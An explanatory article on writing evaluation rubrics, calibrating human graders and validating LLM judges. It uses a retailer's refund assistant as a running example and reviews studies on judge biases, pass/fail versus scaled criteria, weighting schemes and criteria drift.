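# Evaluation rubrics and the calibration of human graders for LLM judges

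## What rubrics, graders and LLM judges are, and why the order of work matters

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work, with a description of what each verdict or score means. Schools and testing companies have long used rubrics to grade essays. Teams that build AI assistants now write them too, and often give them to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to score what another model wrote. People call the scoring model an LLM judge. It is much faster and cheaper than human readers, so teams are tempted to use it before they know what its scores mean. The opposite order is to write the criteria, get human graders to interpret them the same way, and only then rely on a judge. The argument for this order is short, and each of its steps has critics.

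Suppose a retailer accepts returns within 30 days of delivery and runs a support assistant that handles refund requests. The assistant can look up an order, explain the policy, issue the refund or pass the customer to a member of staff. A customer writes that her kettle came on March 3 and asks how long she has to return it. The team's reference answer is "You can return the kettle until April 2."

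The simplest way to score the assistant's reply is to compare its characters or words with the model answer. Suppose one reply, "You can return the kettle until April 20", is wrong and another, "Sure, mail it back by the second of April", is right. Exact matching fails both. A search for the characters "April 2" passes the wrong reply, since "April 20" contains them, and fails the right one. Token F1, a common measure of word overlap, combines the share of the reply's words that occur in the model answer with the share of the model answer's words that occur in the reply. If every word counts, the wrong reply scores 0.88 and the right one 0.24.

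The same problem arises with much simpler answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a question whose recorded answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A model may well answer "the FBI" or "F.B.I.", and matching rules both reject correct answers like these and accept wrong ones. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared exact matching with LLM judges on short factual answers, and in the most extreme pairing the judge's score was 81.9 points higher than the exact-match score. A comparison of another judge's verdicts with human ones indicated that the matching was at fault.

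Refund replies are harder still to grade, because a good one may also apologize, ask for the order number or explain an exception, and no list of model answers can cover every good reply. Code can still do part of the grading. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, outlines a test for a refund agent. A program checks that the refund went through, and an LLM with a rubric judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

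### The vocabulary

A quality dimension is one broad respect in which a reply can be good or bad, such as accuracy or tone. Nobody can grade "accuracy" as it stands, so a rubric breaks it into criteria. Each criterion is a single gradable statement. Two lines of the retailer's rubric might run:

| Dimension | Criterion | Met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | States the correct refund deadline | The reply gives the last day for a return, in any wording, and the day agrees with the policy | The day is wrong, or the reply names none |
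| Tone | Acknowledges the customer's trouble | The reply mentions the specific problem that the customer reported | The reply ignores the problem or offers only a stock apology |

Without the two right-hand columns, this would be a checklist, and each reader would have to decide alone what counts as meeting it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) define a rubric by the same two parts in *Autorubric*, which presents an open-source toolkit for this kind of scoring. They object to the common view that a rubric is just a prompt, because the choices of criteria, scales and weights can each change the result. Many rubrics also include anchors, which are example outputs attached to a verdict or score level. For example, the "second of April" reply could be an anchor for "met" on the deadline criterion.

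A grader is a person who scores outputs using the rubric, although usage varies and Anthropic applies the word to any scoring logic, including code. An LLM judge is a model prompted to do the grader's job; some papers call it an autorater. Reference labels are the human verdicts used as the standard for the judge, and judge validation means measuring how often the judge's verdicts match them.

"Calibration" is the most confusing of these words. In forecasting, a model is well calibrated if the events it calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and the subtitle of *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* uses the word in that sense. Grader calibration means training and checking human graders until they apply the rubric alike, and has nothing to do with probabilities. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General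 Test*, say the practice sets used for this provide evidence that raters "have understood and internalized the rubrics" and can score accurately along the whole scale. Writers on LLM judges use the word in still other ways. Anthropic writes about calibrating a judge against human experts, which is closer to judge validation, and Rao and Callison-Burch use "few-shot calibration" to mean putting labeled examples into the judge's prompt.

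### Where the practice comes from

Complaints about graders who disagree are older than the modern rubric. Turnitin, a company that sells software to schools, quotes a writer named Noyes, who in 1912 wanted a standard that would "mean the same thing to all people in all places". That same year, Milo Hillegas published a scale made of sample compositions, ranging from nearly incomprehensible prose to Jane Austen, and teachers graded pupils' work by comparing it with the samples. In *Adapting VALUEs*, Grouling (2022) traces the history from that scale to the present in a chapter called *What Is Old Is New Again*. She is critical of the early scales, which principals also used to rate teachers.

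By her account, the first recognizable modern rubric grew out of a study for the Educational Testing Service (ETS). In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) looked for the reasons readers disagreed about student essays, and their work led to a scale with separate scores for ideas, form, style, mechanics and wording. Grader calibration took shape in 1966, when three other researchers had readers score sample papers and discuss them as a group until they agreed. Most scoring programs at ETS now require raters to take calibration tests every day before they start scoring.

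LLM judges came into use in 2023, when multiple-choice tests were no longer adequate for comparing chat assistants. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the method its usual name and an early systematic test. They wrote 80 questions with follow-ups, collected some 3,000 expert votes on which of two answers was better, and ran a public voting site. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with the human votes more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

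Rao and Callison-Burch now call LLM judging the default approach for evaluating generated text at scale. In industry, it is mostly used alongside human review. LangChain, which sells agent tools, surveyed 1,340 people at the end of 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. Among organizations that evaluate their agents, 59.8 percent used human review and 53.3 percent used LLM judges, while few used the older overlap metrics. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found human checks in 74 percent of 31 deployed systems and LLM judges in 52 percent. In its case studies, every team that used an LLM judge also used human review.

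### Reliability and validity

Suppose a grader at the retailer gives higher scores to longer replies. If she scores the same batch on Monday and again on Friday, her scores will match because the lengths haven't changed. Her scores are reliable, meaning that the same reply gets the same verdict each time. But they aren't valid, because they measure length and the team wanted to know whether the replies were correct. A second grader with the same preference would agree with her almost perfectly, and the team would probably take their agreement as a sign that the grading was sound.

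*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies these terms to LLM judges. They come from measurement theory, which developed in psychology, education and political science. The theory divides measurement errors into random and systematic. Repeating a measurement reveals random error but not systematic error, such as a bias toward longer answers. *What Is Old Is New Again* recounts that Franklin Johnson, a school administrator, had recognized this problem by 1913. He compared grading by the Hillegas scale to finding a weight with a yardstick, which gives consistent readings of the wrong quantity.

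LLM judges have also favored longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer as better in 91.3 percent of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7 percent. The judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, so a simple consistency check would have missed this bias.

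Those models are obsolete, but a judge can still be stable without being valid. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality being judged unchanged, and change it when a minimal edit alters that quality. Judges that met a high bar for stability scored 0.945 on stability but only 0.319 on responsiveness to real changes. At the retailer, such a judge would rightly ignore a rewording of the "April 2" reply but might also ignore a change of the date to "April 20". Human labels are open to doubt too, because a predictor that uses only surface form reproduced 67.4 percent of the human votes from the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built. Some of that well-known 80 percent agreement may therefore be agreement about form.

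### The argument for criteria first

The argument for the order of work has four premises:

1. A score means no more than the criterion behind it.
2. People who read a criterion differently supply no single standard.
3. A team can check an LLM judge only against some standard outside the judge.
4. Teams change their product to raise the score they watch.

If all four premises hold, a team that starts with the judge will base product decisions on scores whose meaning nobody has settled. The team should therefore define its criteria and calibrate its graders before it automates scoring. It can still run a judge on the first day out of curiosity, as long as it does not act on the scores.

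Teams overlook the obvious point that a score means no more than its criterion. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored an experiment in which several LLM agents worked together while a judge counted hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as true. The judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. A stronger model would not have helped, since the labels from three capable judges led to the same error under the same scoring. The error also varied with the treatment under study, which biased the comparison. The retailer would have the same problem with a judge that flags every wrong date, because it would penalize the reply "Our old page gave April 20, but your deadline is April 2." Critics reply that graders discover their criteria by grading outputs, an effect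 known as criteria drift, so nobody can fix the criteria at the start.

Long before LLMs, Diederich and colleagues had 53 readers from six fields, including English teachers, lawyers and business executives, grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-level scale, with no attempt to align their standards. Ninety-four percent of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades. The median correlation between readers was .31, where 1 would mean that they ranked the papers identically. Refund replies are shorter than essays, but graders can still disagree about what "resolves the customer's problem" means: one passes a clear explanation of why no refund is due, and another passes only money returned. An average of their verdicts reflects neither interpretation. Anthropic's proposed test of a good task is whether two experts, working independently, would reach the same pass or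 fail verdict. Explicit criteria seem to help LLM judges too. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reviews education studies that report that LLM scores agree with human ones when tasks are structured and criteria are explicit. But some disagreement is legitimate, and Diederich's 53 readers fell into five "schools of thought" whose standards differed systematically.

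A judge has to be checked against a standard outside itself, because running it twice tests only its reliability. Testing its validity requires knowing the right verdict from another source, which for open-ended replies usually means people. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compared human raters with a GPT-5.4 judge on an assistant similar to the retailer's, which answers students' questions about policy. Both scored its replies from 0 to 2 using the same rubric. On groundedness, meaning whether a reply kept to the policy text that the system had retrieved, the averages were close, at 1.632 for the people and 1.667 for the judge. But agreement on individual replies, corrected so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was only 0.400. On correctness, the judge's average was higher than the people's, at 1.442 against 1.240, and agreement fell to 0.144.

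Low agreement of this kind is hard to interpret without knowing how well the people agree among themselves. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls human agreement the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on subjective rubrics, because nobody can reasonably expect a judge to match raters more closely than they match one another. A team with uncalibrated graders therefore cannot tell whether the fault lies with the judge or with the standard it is measured against. Judges might instead check one another, but early results are mixed. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743 on one dataset by filtering out criteria on which judges disagreed. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote contested criteria and got five judges to agree more on one dataset, with no detectable gain in agreement with human experts.

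Wrong scores do harm because people act on them. Anthropic warns that a team that tests only whether an assistant searches the web when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything; its own staff had to write tests in both directions for Claude. A retailer that tracks the share of customers who receive a refund should expect, after enough rounds of improvement, an assistant that refunds even two-year-old purchases. Scores can also shape a model with hardly any human involvement. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, use rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model toward whatever scores well. Still, a rough metric may be enough in some cases. Anthropic grants that young teams get far on manual testing and intuition, and in *CUS-QA* (2025), where many of the answers were names, plain string overlap correlated above 0.85 with human judgments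 of correctness when whole systems were compared.

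## Writing criteria that different graders will read the same way

The retailer's first rubric might have a single line, "The reply is helpful." Suppose a customer writes that the kettle that came on March 3 leaks and has ruined a tablecloth, and asks how long she has to return it. The assistant answers, "April 2. Use the returns form in your account." One grader passes this reply because it is correct and the customer can act on it. Another fails it because it ignores the ruined tablecloth. Both judgments fit the rubric, because "helpful" covers both accuracy and manner, and the rubric doesn't specify how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

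The team can instead list what it wants from a reply and grade each item alone. Four criteria cover most of what "helpful" meant here:

| Criterion | Anchor for "met" | Anchor for "not met" | When to answer "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct refund deadline | "Sure, mail it back by the second of April" | "You can return the kettle until April 20" | The order record has no delivery date |
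| Tells the customer how to start the return | "Use the returns form in your account" | "You're welcome to return it" | The reply links to a page that the grader cannot open |
| Claims no action that the assistant did not take | "I've issued your refund", and the log shows a refund | The same words, and the log shows no refund | The log is missing |
| Acknowledges the customer's trouble | "I'm sorry about the leak and your tablecloth" | "We apologize for any inconvenience" | The customer's message is cut off |

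The cold reply meets the first three criteria and fails the fourth, and the two graders should now agree on all four verdicts. They may still disagree about whether a correct but cold reply is good enough to send. Under the old rubric line, each grader decided this on their own for each reply. Now the retailer can decide it once, when it chooses how to combine the verdicts.

Some replies fall between the anchors. "You have 30 days from delivery" is true, and the customer could work out the date from it, so some graders will pass it as a statement of the deadline. The retailer might rule that it fails the criterion, because she asked how long she had and still has to work out the date. The opposite ruling would also be defensible, but either way the rubric should include the case, the ruling and the reason. A grader who knows the reason can also judge replies that nobody anticipated, such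 as "you have about four weeks".

"Cannot tell" is for missing evidence only. If graders may also use it when they hesitate, they will use it on the hard cases, where the team most needs verdicts. "Does not apply" is a separate verdict, and is the right one on the fourth line when a customer reports no trouble. Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit lets an LLM judge return "cannot assess", and the team chooses whether to skip the criterion, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a failure. A reply that meets three of the retailer's lines and gets "cannot tell" on the log line scores 1.00 if the team skips that line and 0.75 if the line counts as zero. A week of broken logging would then shift the average even though the assistant had not changed, so the team should report the number of "cannot tell" verdicts separately.

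Code can check some parts of the rubric without a judge. *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on the subject, recommends looking for a code check first. In their example, an assistant that manages contacts is asked to add one, and a program then queries the database to confirm that exactly one matching record exists. The retailer can likewise check that its assistant issued one refund for the right amount. Other evaluations combine both kinds of grading. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) describes a benchmark that pairs yes/no checks written for each task with a five-criterion expert rubric, and merges the results into one score from 0 to 100. Code covers only what somebody thought to encode, so a refund of the right amount passes the check even if the customer wanted a replacement.

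### Pass or fail, or a scale

*AI Evals* argues against grading tone from 1 to 5, which many teams prefer because they think five levels carry more information than two. Graders differ over what separates a 3 from a 4, they choose middle scores to avoid a decision, and the team needs a larger sample to detect a real change. A team that wants to see gradual progress can count yes/no items instead, for example by reporting that a reply contained four of five expected facts.

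Some evidence for this comes from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tests "deep research" agents that search the web and write long reports. The team collected 101 research requests and had people write 20 to 43 criteria for each, 2,593 in all. Nine annotators and three LLM judges graded 303 reports. The team measured the judges' agreement with the annotators using macro F1, which scores how accurately a judge identifies each verdict and averages the scores. Agreement was between 0.53 and 0.57 when the options were "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", and rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when the team merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied".

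Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad. But their comparison gives the two-verdict version an advantage. Merging two verdicts removes every disagreement between them, which accounts for some of the rise in agreement. The three agents also finished in the same order under both schemes, so partial credit did no visible damage to the ranking.

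Rao and Callison-Burch used both yes/no and ordered criteria to grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the reference label 87 percent of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion. On four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly only 38 to 58 percent of the time but came within one level 85 to 93 percent of the time. Because only one criterion was yes/no, Rao and Callison-Burch decline to say which type is more reliable in general.

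Pass/fail is the better starting point for the retailer, because the team has to decide whether a reply is fit to send, and there is no useful middle grade for a wrong deadline. A scale could be worth the extra work later if nearly every reply passes on tone and the team still wants to know which of two versions is warmer. Each level would then need its own description and anchor.

### General criteria, criteria for one case, and HealthBench

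A criterion can be general, such as "States the correct refund deadline" for any conversation about a return, or specific to one case, such as "Gives April 2 as the last day" for the return of a particular kettle. General criteria let graders learn one rubric and let the team compare scores across conversations, but each grader has to work out what "correct" means every time. Case-specific criteria remove that work, but somebody has to write new ones for every test.

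Arora and colleagues released HealthBench, the best-known rubric benchmark for LLMs, in 2025 to test how models handle realistic health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries created the rubrics for its 5,000 conversations. Arora and colleagues count 48,562 criteria in all. Most apply to a single conversation, but another 34, called consensus criteria, recur across many. One of these concerns referring emergencies to care.

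*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), a study of cases where physicians disagreed over whether a reply met a criterion, describes how HealthBench scores replies. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 grades each criterion separately as met or not met, so only the points allow for gradation. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

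*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's grading prompt and settings to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. GPT-4.1 checked 41,180 criteria, each in a separate request. About 85 percent of the criteria were each specific to one conversation, and about 30 percent described something a reply should avoid.

The retailer does not have 262 physicians, but it can get most of the benefit by keeping its four general criteria and attaching the relevant facts to each test case. The note for the kettle case would be "deadline: April 2; no refund issued." Graders can then use the same rubric for every case without having to calculate the deadline themselves.

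### Equal weights, unequal weights or a veto

The four verdicts still have to be combined into one decision about the reply. Compare the cold reply with a warm but incorrect one: "I'm so sorry about the leak and your tablecloth! You have until April 20, and you can use the returns form in your account." Each fails one of the four criteria, so with equal weights both score 0.75, even though the second may cause the customer to lose her refund.

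Unequal weights separate them. If the deadline counts 5, the next step 2, the claim about actions 2 and the acknowledgment 1, the cold reply scores 0.9 and the warm one 0.5. These numbers have an odd consequence, however. An empty reply claims no action, so it meets the third criterion and earns 0.2 for saying nothing. The remedy is to turn the criterion around and attach a penalty, as in "Claims an action that the assistant did not take: −5." HealthBench and *ResearchRubrics* both use negative points of this kind. The formula in Sharma and colleagues is typical:

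score = (sum of weight × verdict over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

A verdict counts as 1 if the reply satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it partly satisfies it, and 0 otherwise. A penalized error subtracts points from the numerator of the score but doesn't change the maximum.

Weights need a justification, and the retailer's 5, 2, 2 and 1 are guesses. A team could fit weights to later outcomes, such as complaints, if it has the data. Sharma and colleagues tie their weights to descriptions on a scale from −5 to +5. They call a criterion mandatory if it is worth 4 or 5, which they define as one "without which the response is fundamentally flawed or incorrect". They point out that a total of 60 percent might reflect dangerous gaps or only a lack of polish. Yet their formula adds mandatory and optional points together, so a report can miss a mandatory item and make up the lost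 points on other criteria.

A veto, where one failed check is enough to reject a reply, prevents that. *AI Evals* suggests a "pass all" rate, which counts only the replies that pass every check. It warns against complicated weighted scores because nobody can tell what improved when a score rises from 3.2 to 3.7. The strict version of "pass all" is too harsh for the retailer, since it fails the cold reply along with the wrong one. The guide also offers a version grouped by severity, which suits this case. A wrong deadline or a false claim about a refund would block a release, while the team would track missing instructions and cold replies separately as faults it can tolerate for a while.

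A scoring threshold falls between a sum and a veto. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) present a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases, each with exactly 30 equally weighted yes/no criteria. They worried that a reply could collect scattered points while leaving out key safety checks. A reply therefore scores zero if it meets fewer than 10 criteria, 1/21 of the credit if it meets 10, and another 1/21 for each further criterion, up to full credit at 30. Any 10 criteria are enough to reach the threshold, so no single criterion acts as a veto. Zheng, Li and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights ignore how severe an error is, and leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

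They set the threshold at ten because physicians who wrote their own answers to a sample of the cases met, on average, only 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34 percent. The eleven models they tested averaged between 39.6 and 52.1 percent, under a GPT-5.1 judge that they describe as strict. A long list of desirable items rewards whoever mentions the most, and busy physicians write short answers, so the gap does not establish that the models are better doctors. Sharma and colleagues also found that longer reports scored somewhat higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 for two of their agents, and could not say how much of this came from real content. Each positive criterion the retailer adds will likewise give the assistant another incentive to write more, which is a reason to stop at four or five.

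### One overall verdict or several

Educators call a rubric holistic if the grader applies all its criteria at once and gives one score, and analytic if each criterion gets its own score. The retailer's table is analytic. A holistic rubric is quicker to use, and it lets an experienced grader consider how qualities affect each other, which adding up separate scores would miss. For example, a cheerful tone can make a reply's bad news worse. An analytic rubric shows which part of a reply failed and which criterion the graders disagree about. Results are mixed on whether it also brings an LLM judge's scores closer to people's.

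The most detailed study is *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026). It used two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and two tasks that people had already scored. The first task was scoring student essays from three assignments. People had given each essay one holistic score and, in a later dataset, separate scores for qualities such as organization and word choice. The second task was rating how well models followed 50 instructions, with five outputs for each. Three experts had rated the outputs on a 1-to-5 scale and answered yes/no questions about parts of the instruction.

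The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares rankings. Among all possible pairs of essays, C is the number that the human and the judge put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties, tau is (C − D) ÷ (C + D). A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and 0.5 means that the two agree on three pairs in four. To correct for ties, the study divides C − D by √((C + D + H)(C + D + J)) instead, where H counts the pairs tied only in the human scores and J those tied only in the judge's. Huynh and colleagues chose a ranking measure because judges often score within a narrower range than people do. But a judge can be too lenient with every essay and still get a high tau, which would matter to a retailer with a pass mark.

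They gave each judge the analytic criteria in three ways: all in one call, one call per criterion, and one call per criterion with added context and three example outputs of high, medium and low quality. The human scores stayed the same throughout. A selection of the results shows how uneven the effects were:

| What the judge scored | Judge | All criteria in one call | One call each | One call each, with context and examples |
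|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice, first essay assignment | GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Word choice, first essay assignment | Llama 3.1 | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Content, third essay assignment | GPT-4o | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.676 |
| Content, third essay assignment | Llama 3.1 | 0.648 | 0.680 | 0.694 |
| Instruction following | GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Instruction following | Llama 3.1 | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

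Adding context and examples helped GPT-4o on all 13 essay criteria, in most cases significantly. On the first assignment, the same edits made Llama significantly worse on three of the five criteria. Because context and examples were added together, the study cannot separate their effects. Asking each question in a separate call had its largest effect on instruction following, where a judge that answered all the questions at once tended strongly to answer "yes". Huynh and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which a first impression affects every later verdict. On the essays, the gain from separate calls was smaller, and GPT-4o sometimes did better with everything in one call.

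Splitting the overall judgment did not reliably raise agreement. On instruction following, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.536 with the holistic rubric, 0.585 with that rubric plus examples, and 0.464 with yes/no questions asked in separate calls. One reason may be that the study scored the yes/no answers by the share that were "yes", as though every part of an instruction mattered equally. On the essays, GPT-4o gained from splitting mainly on the first assignment, which had the most complicated holistic rubric. Huynh and colleagues infer that complexity hurts agreement. This is plausible but weakly supported, because they did not vary complexity on its own, and on that same assignment Llama agreed best with people when it used the holistic rubric.

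Huynh and colleagues also found that, with the edited rubrics, the ranking from GPT-4o's combined analytic scores matched its holistic ranking at 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for the human graders. They take this as a sign that the judge has settled on a consistent understanding of essay quality. It could equally mean that the judge forms one impression of an essay and bases every score on it, instead of applying the criteria separately. The human figures are lower partly because different people did the two rounds of scoring, under instructions that did not fully match.

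Both judges are old (the GPT-4o version dates from November 2024 and Llama 3.1 from the same year), so readers should not expect exactly these effects from a current model. But an edit will probably still be able to help one judge and hurt another, so a retailer that changes its judge model should test the rubric again.

### Does a single rubric beat a split one?

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published a report whose title gives its answer. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of getting an LLM to score open-ended work:

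- The single rubric puts the instructions, the scale and the reply into one call.
- In metaprompting, an LLM first rewrites the rubric with more structure, a persona and examples.
- The list-of-items method asks about each required item in a separate call and adds up the yes/no verdicts.
- In criteria decomposition, a model called o4-mini turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm fits the weights to 85 machine-written examples.
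- The last method uses DSPy, a software tool that tunes the prompt automatically, again on machine-written examples.

They tried these on student essays, attempts to make models produce harmful content, and two sets of biology tasks, with five models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families. They measured the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale.

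The headline reduction in this error, 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from using a better judge model. The baselines were weaker models using the same single rubric, so the figure does not compare that rubric with the other methods. The detailed results do, and they mostly favor the single rubric. On the harmful-content task, GPT-4.1's error was 0.098 with the single rubric and 0.235 with decomposition, and the other four models also did worse with decomposition. On the essays, GPT-4.1's error was nearly the same with both methods, at 0.134 and 0.136.

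The RAND study's results conflict less with the retailer's table than they seem to. The criteria that failed in the study were a model's rewrite of a human rubric, with weights fitted to artificial data. Criteria that people wrote for separate grading did not fail in the same way. In one of the biology sets, the experts' rubric was already a list of up to 22 items per question, and the "single rubric" method presented the whole list at once. On that set, grading the items separately reduced the error of the three smaller models (Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 0.263 to 0.155) and slightly raised it for the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to consider many criteria at once. On the other biology set, all five models did worse with separate items.

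The RAND team also wanted one accurate total, but a retailer needs separate scores to learn that its assistant gets deadlines right and sounds cold. The study did not test whether people agree more on split criteria, which was the reason for splitting "helpful." Its results do weaken the assumption that more structure makes a judge more accurate. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. The retailer can follow that advice and keep its table by putting all four criteria in one call, asking for four verdicts, and using separate calls only if those match the human labels better. They did not test models that reason at length before answering, so the comparison has yet to be made for current judges.

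### Examples, extra wording and one decisive clause

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2025) tested how much detail LLM judges need about a criterion by giving them increasing amounts of instruction on eight sets of human-scored texts. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human scores was 0.414 when the prompt mentioned only "quality", 0.468 when it named the criterion, and 0.469 when it added a definition and a description of every score. Naming the criterion therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement, but the criteria were mostly familiar qualities such as fluency and coherence, which a model has already learned in training. Averaged over the judges, full descriptions did help with the less ordinary criteria in two collections of stories, in one case raising the correlation from 0.273 to 0.340. A criterion such as "correct deadline" needs a description because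 no model will have learned the retailer's return policy in training.

Examples usually help a little. Sharma and colleagues added short ones in brackets to their criteria, such as the name of a study that a good report might cite, and agreement between judge and annotators rose by about 1 to 4 points. Rao and Callison-Burch showed a judge five graded answers to chemistry exam questions, and its accuracy rose from 78.0 to 80.7 percent, with 54 verdicts becoming right and 32 becoming wrong. Explaining the examples may matter as much as including them. When Huynh and colleagues cut the number of essay examples from between 10 and 18 to three, GPT-4o's agreement fell on the two assignments whose examples came with explanations and rose slightly on the one whose examples had none.

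Having a model elaborate the criteria, however, can make grading worse. When Sharma and colleagues had an LLM add qualifiers and examples to their criteria, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points. They suspect that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant. If so, the judge and the annotators were applying different criteria, however clear the new text was. Metaprompting, the RAND method in which a model expands the rubric, raised GPT-4.1's error on harmful content to 0.436, from 0.098 with the plain version, though it made almost no difference on essays. A team can still ask a model for a draft, but someone who knows what the criterion was meant to measure has to check every added phrase.

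One phrase in a prompt can change a judge's results. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges that compare two answers and may declare a tie. When two answers had the same content but one also had source labels and citations, GPT-5.5 preferred that one 85.8 percent of the time on one set of questions. The usual fix for this bias is to tell the judge to ignore such additions, so they wrote five versions of the prompt, ranging from no warning to a very strict one.

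They then tried the prompts on 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out a step of the supporting evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. Under the fourth prompt, the judge had to disregard presentation but could use completeness as a tiebreaker, and GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer 99 percent of the time. The fifth prompt required a tie if two answers gave the same correct final answer and differed only in listed respects, which included "support-chain detail" along with formatting and length. Under that prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer 2 percent of the time and declared a tie the other 98 percent. The share of complete answers chosen also fell between the fourth and fifth prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 71.5 to 11 percent, and for DeepSeek V4-Flash, from 79 to 15 percent.

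A smaller check tested the clause separately on 50 pairs of answers to financial questions, shown in both orders. Claude chose the more complete answer 91 percent of the time under a reworded version of the fourth prompt, while a variant that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced ties every time. Zhao and colleagues intended the strictest prompt as a stress test, so its result is close to true by definition. The fourth prompt is more worrying, because it explicitly allowed for completeness and Claude still called 28.5 percent of the original pairs ties. Accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones stayed at 93 percent or higher, so a team that tested only for that would have missed the problem with ties.

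The retailer could easily write such a clause. Suppose its judge favors long apologies, and somebody adds, "If two replies give the same correct deadline, treat them as equal." The judge would stop rewarding padding, but it would also stop distinguishing the cold answer about the kettle from one that mentions the leak and the tablecloth, so the fourth criterion in the table would no longer have any effect. It would be safer to instruct the judge to ignore the length of an apology but check whether the reply mentions the customer's specific problem. Before adopting this instruction, the team should test it on a few pairs of replies whose differences are already known, including the cold reply and a warm one with the same deadline.

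## Whether criteria can be settled before anyone has seen the outputs

The retailer wrote its four criteria from its returns policy and a few imagined replies. Suppose its graders now open the first real conversations. In one, a customer gives her order number in her first message, and the assistant asks for it again before answering. The reply gets the deadline right, explains how to start the return, claims nothing false and mentions the leak, so it meets every criterion. The graders all think the reply is bad, and reading the conversation has made them want a fifth criterion.

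People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for this circular problem. If every batch of outputs changes the criteria, nobody can follow the advice to write the rubric first.

### Nine practitioners and 100 tweets

They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks on an LLM's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidates that agree best with those marks.

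Nine people who built LLM products for a living tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. GPT-3.5 had instructions to pick out up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. The participants had to put together a set of checks on the outputs. They could start by asking for suggested criteria, writing their own or grading some outputs. Six asked for suggestions, one wrote a criterion and then asked for suggestions, and two graded first.

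Both people who graded first found it useful, and one said it had revealed rules missing from the model's instructions. Others regretted skipping it, and one told the researchers, "You should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants began with the rule that everything the model extracted must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most be proper nouns. Another participant was unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

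Several people went back and changed grades they had already given. One person instead twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This consistency would look like reliability to anyone who saw only the grades.

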